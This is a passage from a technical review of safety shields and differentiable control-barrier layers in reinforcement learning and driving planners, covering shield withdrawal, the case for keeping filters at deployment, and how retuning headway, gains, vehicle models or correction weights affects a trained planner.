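The four agents played about equally well with the shield on. When it was removed, all three agents that had trained with a shield did worse than the one that hadn't. The penalty recovered less than half of the lost performance.

This effect is weaker than in CBF-RL, where the penalty more than offset the filter's harm. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls on actions that could lead to a collision several moves later, which makes its cause harder to learn. The agent without a shield was also harder to outperform than Yang and colleagues' unfiltered robot because it learned from a much better reward signal, in which the penalty for losing was as large as the reward for winning.

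#### Gradual withdrawal

If suddenly removing the shield exposes an agent to situations it has never had to handle, training could include a period in which the shield is only partly active. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six small grid worlds where agents see only part of their surroundings. Carr and colleagues warn that an agent will rely too heavily on a shield that disappears suddenly.

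The shield stayed fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. After that, it either switched off at once or acted at each decision with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Under gradual withdrawal, some unsafe actions get through and lower the reward while the shield still blocks most of the others. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

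| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual withdrawal | 27 | 5 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |

Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, there were only half as many violations as in training without a shield, the opposite of what happened in Snake. The agents seem to have continued learning after the switch-off, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies. Early training with a shield also made it easier to find the goal. In one world, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. Shielded training may therefore be a good start for an agent that can keep learning without the shield, but poor preparation for an agent whose policy is fixed.

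Carr and colleagues propose withdrawing a shield mainly when it is too cautious and the task is one where a violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. For a driving planner, the safety layer would have to be withdrawn in a simulator, during training in which the planner's own actions have consequences. When a planner learns by imitating recorded drives, an unsafe proposal doesn't cause a crash, so withdrawing the layer would mean finishing training with ordinary imitation.

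### The missing test for driving planners

No published study is known to report a crash rate for a driving planner that was trained jointly with a differentiable safety layer and then tested without it. The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose work on the camera-guided car described earlier includes drives with and without the layer. These drives show the effect of removing the layer only if both versions used the same trained weights, and the results from the real car are individual trajectories. Cao and Borrelli also ran racing tests without their filter, but that filter had never been a layer in the network.

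Papers on driving planners more often compare the complete system with a separately trained planner that never had a layer. That comparison measures the benefit of using a layer, but it can't be used to predict how a planner that has adapted to its layer will perform when the layer fails. In CBF-RL, the policy that never had a filter succeeded 51.4% of the time. After the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter succeeded 38.7% of the time, while the one trained with the filter and the penalty succeeded 92.7% of the time.

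Other ablations have similar limits. The planner-only result of Xiong and colleagues may come from before joint training. Meng and colleagues discard the network's initial plan rather than the optimizer that adjusts it.

*Beyond Planning* (2026) trains a driving planner through a differentiable control stage rather than a safety layer, and retrains most of its variants after each change. The variant that matched the expert's commands most closely on recorded data drove significantly worse than the full system. Comparing a planner's raw proposals with an expert's commands on recorded drives therefore can't replace testing how the car drives with the layer switched off.

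A proper test would run the same weights on the same routes with the layer on and off, and would also include a planner trained for the same amount without a layer. The test could turn the layer off briefly, since a software fault might disable it for only a second. In the car-following example, with a gap of 40 m, a planner that proposes +1 m/s² would bring the car 2.3 m inside the required headway in that second. When the layer came back with a gain of 1, it would have to brake at 4.1 m/s². A planner that proposed −0.5 m/s² would still have 1.15 m to spare.

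### Removing the filter or keeping it

Yang and colleagues train their policy so that the filter can be removed at deployment, because the filter needs an estimate of the robot's state, which is noisy on a humanoid, and computing power, which is limited. Gadipudi and colleagues also train for removal because their central filter needs the position and proposed command of every robot. For 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds.

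These reasons are weaker for a single car. The layers described earlier solve their programs in under a millisecond, and the car doesn't need other drivers' intended commands. Noise also affects the planner, with or without a filter. But a layer can still do harm when its inputs are wrong, as with the camera errors above.

The opposing position is to train with a filter and keep it permanently. Könighofer and colleagues conclude from their Snake results that agents trained with a shield still need it afterwards, and Yun and colleagues say the same of their layer. Their formal guarantee covers the network and the layer together, not the network alone.

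#### The optimality result

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the main theoretical argument for keeping the filter. It sets out to refute the common belief that a filter must limit how well a policy can perform. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely.
- The environment and the reward follow the same rules throughout, and the reward is bounded.
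- The filter is perfect in the sense defined earlier, and doesn't change over time.

Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the training algorithm. An algorithm that reliably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. The earlier equivalence between the best filtered policy and the best safe policy extends to nearly optimal policies, so a filtered policy within ε of the best filtered policy is also within ε of the best safe one. The practical advice is to train with the most permissive filter available and deploy the policy with that same filter.

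Tests in the Safety Gymnasium simulator used a small wheeled robot in two tasks, with five training runs per method. One filter approved an action only if a simulation showed that the robot could still stop safely afterward. It prevented every violation during training, and the policies trained with it performed at least as well as two methods without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

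As explained earlier, an optimal policy's own proposals may still be unsafe. The theorem's assumptions are also hard to meet on a road. Traffic patterns change, and another driver can cut in and put the car outside the safe set. Most barrier filters are also more restrictive than a perfect filter, which intervenes only when it must. In the car-following example, the layer with a gain of 1 starts braking at a gap of 40 m. A perfect filter would let the follower hold its speed until the gap is 36 m, because with good brakes and no delay between commands, it could then brake at 2.2 m/s² and still keep the required headway. With the layer, a planner can't recover any reward that depends on holding its speed for that extra second, however long it trains.

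*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to two competing robots. With perfect filters, if neither robot can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. Wu and colleagues stress that this depends on using the same filter in training and at deployment. They tested their method in a game where four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field, and it won more often than eight other methods. The theory requires each robot to have an action that is safe whatever its opponent does. Cars on an ordinary two-lane road have no such action, because an oncoming driver could always swerve across the centre line.

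A team can combine the two positions by training the planner to rely on the filter as little as possible and still leaving the filter on. In CBF-RL's navigation task, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did best with the filter on, reaching its goal 99.0% of the time. If the filter had failed, the robot would still have reached its goal about nine times in ten, compared with about four in ten for the policy trained with the filter alone.

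## What happens when the layer is retuned

Engineers may change a safety layer's settings after training. For example, they might lengthen the following distance after an incident or install the same software in a heavier car. The change affects the layer immediately, but the planner keeps its old weights, so it makes the same proposals as before in the same situation unless the new setting is one of its inputs.

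The consequences depend on what changes:

| Change | What still holds without retraining | What the planner has not adapted to |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set (headway, obstacle radius) | The layer enforces the new limit, if the car starts inside the new safe set and the program has a solution | Where the limit now lies |
| Barrier gain | The safe set stays the same for any positive gain | How early and how hard the layer corrects |
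| Vehicle model (mass, tyre friction) | The layer enforces the same limit, if the new model is accurate | How the car responds to commands |
| Correction weights | The safe set and the permitted commands stay the same | Which control the layer changes |

A planner can drive badly with an unfamiliar layer even when the car stays safe. In the simulated cruise control of Yang, Chen and colleagues, the penalty for speed error and control effort averaged 818 for a network trained without its filter and 258 for one trained through it. Retuning is usually a smaller change than adding a filter, but it can cause the same kind of mismatch.

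### Raising the headway

In the car-following example, the follower drives at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at 16 m/s. The planner proposes +1 m/s², and a layer with a learned gain of 0.775 makes the car brake at 0.5 m/s². Suppose an engineer now raises the required headway from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds. The barrier function becomes

b = 40 − 2.0 × 20 = 0

and the barrier condition becomes

(16 − 20) − 2.0u ≥ −p × 0

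which gives u ≤ −2.0 m/s². The gain p multiplies zero, so the limit is the same whatever gain the network outputs. The car has to brake four times as hard as before. The planner observes the same gap and speeds, so it still proposes +1 m/s², and the correction doubles from 1.5 to 3 m/s².

If the brakes can deliver this, the car slows towards 16 m/s and settles 32 m behind the leader instead of 28.8 m. But if the gap had been 38 m when the setting changed, b would have jumped from 2 m to −2 m. The car would then have been outside the new safe set, and a gain of 1 would have required braking at 3 m/s².

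Engineers can avoid the jump by changing the setting while the car is parked, or by phasing it in. If the headway rises by 0.02 seconds every second, the change takes ten seconds. At 20 m/s, the required gap then grows by an extra 0.4 m each second, and the barrier condition has to include this growth. At a gap of 40 m and a gain of 0.775, the car initially brakes at 0.7 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s². Xiong and colleagues note that their handling limits need a similar extra term if those limits vary with time.

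A planner that had learned the 1.8-second rule would also need correcting. If it aimed for exactly that headway, it would keep proposing to close the gap from 32 m to 28.8 m, and the layer would have to keep intervening.

If engineers instead lower the headway from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds, a planner that always proposes to accelerate will move up to the new limit. A planner that has learned to keep 2.0 seconds on its own will stay there, because its proposals already meet the new limit. A planner that relies on the layer is therefore easier to retune to a shorter headway, but more dangerous if the layer fails.

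### Larger and unfamiliar obstacles

Xiao and colleagues tested a changed safe set in simulated robot navigation rather than driving. They trained three networks with an obstacle of 6 m radius, then ran them with larger obstacles. BarrierNet and the network with a fixed-gain filter kept the robot out of the obstacle at every size tested, but the plain network collided. Its inputs were the robot's state and destination, so it followed the same path whatever the obstacle's size.

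BarrierNet's network had the same inputs, and the new radius entered only through the barrier function. The safety layer kept the robot safe by overriding the network's proposals that were still suited to the smaller obstacle.

With larger obstacles, both layered controllers' commands differed more from the expert's, though BarrierNet's path stayed closer to the expert's than the fixed filter's did. The test results cover imitation and safety, but not travel time or control effort. The expert's path around a 6 m obstacle is also a poor standard for judging paths around larger obstacles, which may require wider turns.

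Changing the radius during a run could invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the robot is 10 m from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it at 2 m/s, with a first gain of 0.7. For a 6 m radius, b = 10² − 6² = 64 and ḃ = −40, so ψ₁ = −40 + 0.7 × 64 = 4.8. If the radius grows to 7 m, b falls to 51 and ψ₁ falls to −4.3. The robot is still 3 m from the obstacle, but the theorem requires ψ₁ to be non-negative at the start.

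One way to prepare for such changes is to include them in training. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues train a network on many random obstacles, giving it each one's position, size and orientation. The network outputs only the barrier gains, while a fixed conventional controller supplies the proposals.

They tested this on simulated points moving in a plane, with new random obstacles. Their score measures task performance by adding up the squared distance from the goal throughout a run, so lower is better. Over 200 runs per task, the learned gains barely improved on randomly chosen valid gains in the simplest task (26.7 against 26.9). The learned gains helped much more with two obstacles (40.6 against 62.3), although training had used only one at a time. In a separate example, a network trained on a single fixed obstacle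 scored 36.8 on a new one, while the network trained on many scored 30.3.

The same approach might work for a driving planner. If the planner took the headway as an input and the headway varied during training, it could learn to propose earlier braking when the headway is set to 2.0 seconds. Ma and colleagues kept their controller fixed, so their results show only that the gains can adapt.

### Overriding a learned gain

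An engineer who wants earlier braking can lower a hand-set gain, but a learned gain may store part of what the network learned from the expert, and replacing it would then discard that behaviour.

Suppose the expert brakes at 0.2 m/s² at a gap of 50 m and at 0.5 m/s² at 40 m, with the same two speeds as before. The planner proposes +1 m/s² at both gaps, and training has set the gain to 0.26 at 50 m and 0.775 at 40 m to match the expert. An engineer then wants the car to be more cautious. The table shows the executed acceleration for three ways of changing the gain, with the headway at 1.8 seconds.

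| Gain | At a 50 m gap | At a 40 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.2 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| Constant 0.5 | +1.0 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |
| Learned gain, halved | −1.2 m/s² | −1.4 m/s² |
| Learned gain, but never above 0.5 | −0.2 m/s² | −1.1 m/s² |

A constant gain of 0.5 makes the car brake harder at 40 m, as intended, but accelerate at 50 m, where the expert slowed down. Halving the learned gain makes the car more cautious at both distances. Capping the learned gain adds caution only where it was high. The headway rule holds in every case, so a test that checked only for violations would not detect the unwanted acceleration.

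Ma and colleagues scaled the learned gains in one simulated example, where lower scores are better. The original gains scored 33.9, halving them gave 37.9, and tripling them gave 65.9. Higher gains loosen the constraint. This probably worsens the score because the fixed controller steers towards the goal without allowing for the obstacle, and a looser filter corrects it later and more abruptly.

### Adapting the gain while driving

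Software can also adjust the gain continuously. This is harder with several constraints, because changing their gains independently can leave no command that satisfies them all. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) gives conditions on how the gains may change so that such a command continues to exist.

*Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (Jardali, Yin and Liu, 2026) adapts the gain for simulated and small-scale racing cars. One optimizer chooses which side to pass on, and another computes the steering and acceleration subject to a barrier condition. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets only how fast the barrier function may fall at each step. No single fixed value worked well on every track, while the adaptive policy had the highest overall success rate without tuning for each track.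 The test measures racing performance as well as safety, but its planner is an optimizer that takes the current gain into account, which a neural planner trained with one set of gains would not automatically do.

A network that outputs a gain directly, as BarrierNet's does, does not indicate whether that gain suits an unfamiliar situation. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, therefore use networks to check candidate gains before applying them. Four networks predict how risky each candidate would be over the next few moments and how long it would leave the vehicle moving slowly. The software rejects a candidate if their predictions differ too much or if any of them predicts too high a risk. It then picks the remaining candidate with the least predicted slow driving.

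The tests used several simulated vehicles, including a simple car model that had to get past 24 to 60 moving obstacles. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs per method with the car model. Leaving the permitted area counts as a collision, and the last column averages only the successful runs.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Program had no solution | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
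| Low fixed gain | 3.6% | 93.0% | 3.3% | 45.5 s |
| High fixed gain | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| BarrierNet | 1.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 19.0 s |
| Gains checked before use | 93.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 27.3 s |

Counting only collisions would give the high fixed gain a perfect score, although none of its runs reached the goal. BarrierNet has the shortest mean time, but that average covers only ten runs.

BarrierNet's collisions don't contradict its theorem, because the test included sensor noise and control limits, and each command lasted 0.05 seconds. Its 1% success rate also depends on how Kim and colleagues trained it, so the rate doesn't show how well the method works in general. When no candidate passes in the checking method, the software gradually lowers the gains, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge doesn't guarantee safety either.

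### A heavier car or a slippery road

Suppose the layer converts accelerations into brake force for a 1,500 kg car, and the car now carries an extra 300 kg. A command to brake at 1.1 m/s² then produces only about 0.9 m/s². Correcting the mass in the layer's model fixes this if the brakes can supply the extra force. A planner that proposes accelerations needs no change, but one that proposes brake pressure will propose too little for the heavier car.

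Often nobody knows the new value exactly. A robust filter assumes the worst value in a given range, which is safe but cautious. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that estimates unknown quantities while the system runs. In one simulation, a car subject to an unknown resistance force has to stay 1.8 seconds behind a leader whose speed varies. The online estimate lets the car brake later than a fixed worst-case assumption would, while remaining safe.

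Backup manoeuvres need similar treatment because the software predicts them with the vehicle model. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) estimate the unknown parameters and bounds on the estimation error, and tighten the safety conditions by those bounds. They prove that this keeps the system safe within its control limits. The proof concerns the filter, so it doesn't show how well a planner trained on the old vehicle would drive the new one.

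Xiong and colleagues tested a jointly trained driving planner on roads with a friction coefficient of 0.3–0.5, slipperier than the 0.6–1.0 used in training. The car's mean distance from its path was 2.3 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for a model predictive controller, and both completed every test. The jointly trained system let the car slide more, with a maximum sideslip angle of 2.7°, compared with 1.1° for the controller. Xiong and colleagues note that a larger angle doesn't prove that the driving is unsafe.

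The test results cover driving performance and stability, but not how often the car exceeded its safety limits. It is also unclear whether the layer or the planner adapted to the slippery road, since the layer uses an estimate of road friction and the planner's inputs include tyre-related measurements.

### Changing the correction weights

The correction weights determine how the layer divides a correction between the controls. They have no effect in the car-following example, which has only one control and a hard limit. With two controls, changing them can have a large effect, especially on a planner that has adapted to the old weights.

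In the earlier example, the layer enforced 0.6 × acceleration + 0.8 × steering ≤ 1, and the car needed a steering command of 1 to get around an obstacle. Joint training led the planner to propose (0.93, 1.8), which the layer corrected to (0.33, 1). If an engineer retunes the layer to penalize changes in steering four times as heavily as changes in acceleration, it corrects the same proposal to about (−0.22, 1.42). The new command still meets the limit, but the car now brakes, and it steers over 40% more sharply than it needs to. Retuning would not affect a planner that proposed (0.33, 1) itself, because the layer would have nothing to correct.

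### Planners that accept new constraints

Some recent planners take new rules into account when they form a trajectory, so the rule can change the plan itself and not just the final command. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, built a driving planner that samples 512 possible trajectories and gives each a cost between 0 and 100. An external source, such as a traffic light that broadcasts its state, can add a penalty E between 0 and 1 to any part of a trajectory:

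new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

Changing the penalty requires no retraining. A penalty of 0.5 raises a learned cost of 20 to 60, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 100. The planner sorts the trajectories into 16 groups by type of manoeuvre. It averages the controls within each group, giving more weight to lower-cost trajectories, then picks the group with the lowest overall cost.

In one example, the new information was the area that a car must not enter at a red light. An earlier planner, SparseDrive, proposed only trajectories that entered this area, so choosing among them could not have helped. The new planner found trajectories that stayed out of it. But the penalty is not a hard constraint, because penalized trajectories keep a small weight in the average and the planner doesn't score the averaged trajectory again.

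Abouelazm and colleagues also measured their planner's accuracy and safety on recorded drives in Germany. Its average collision rate was 0.68%, compared with 2.73% for SparseDrive, and its plans were closer to the human driver's path. These tests included no new rule, so they don't measure how reliably the planner follows one or how much performance it loses by doing so.

After the driving planner has produced a trajectory, *DriveSafer* (2026) creates variants with slightly different heading or progress, scores them using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest. Engineers could add a new requirement to the score, but this would help only if one of the variants satisfied it.

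*DiRecT* (2026) is a method for diffusion planners, which refine random noise into a trajectory over many steps. It isn't specific to driving. It accepts new constraints when the planner runs and corrects the predicted final trajectory during the refinement. According to the paper, the softer guidance in earlier methods steers a planner toward meeting a constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will.

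*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that continues to learn after deployment. A vision-language model inspects a robot's plans and suggests corrections. Validated corrections can add new rules to an explicit list, and are also used to retrain the small network that decides which rules apply in a given situation. A driving planner that worked this way could adapt to a new constraint instead of leaving every correction to the safety layer, but engineers would have to retest it as it changed.
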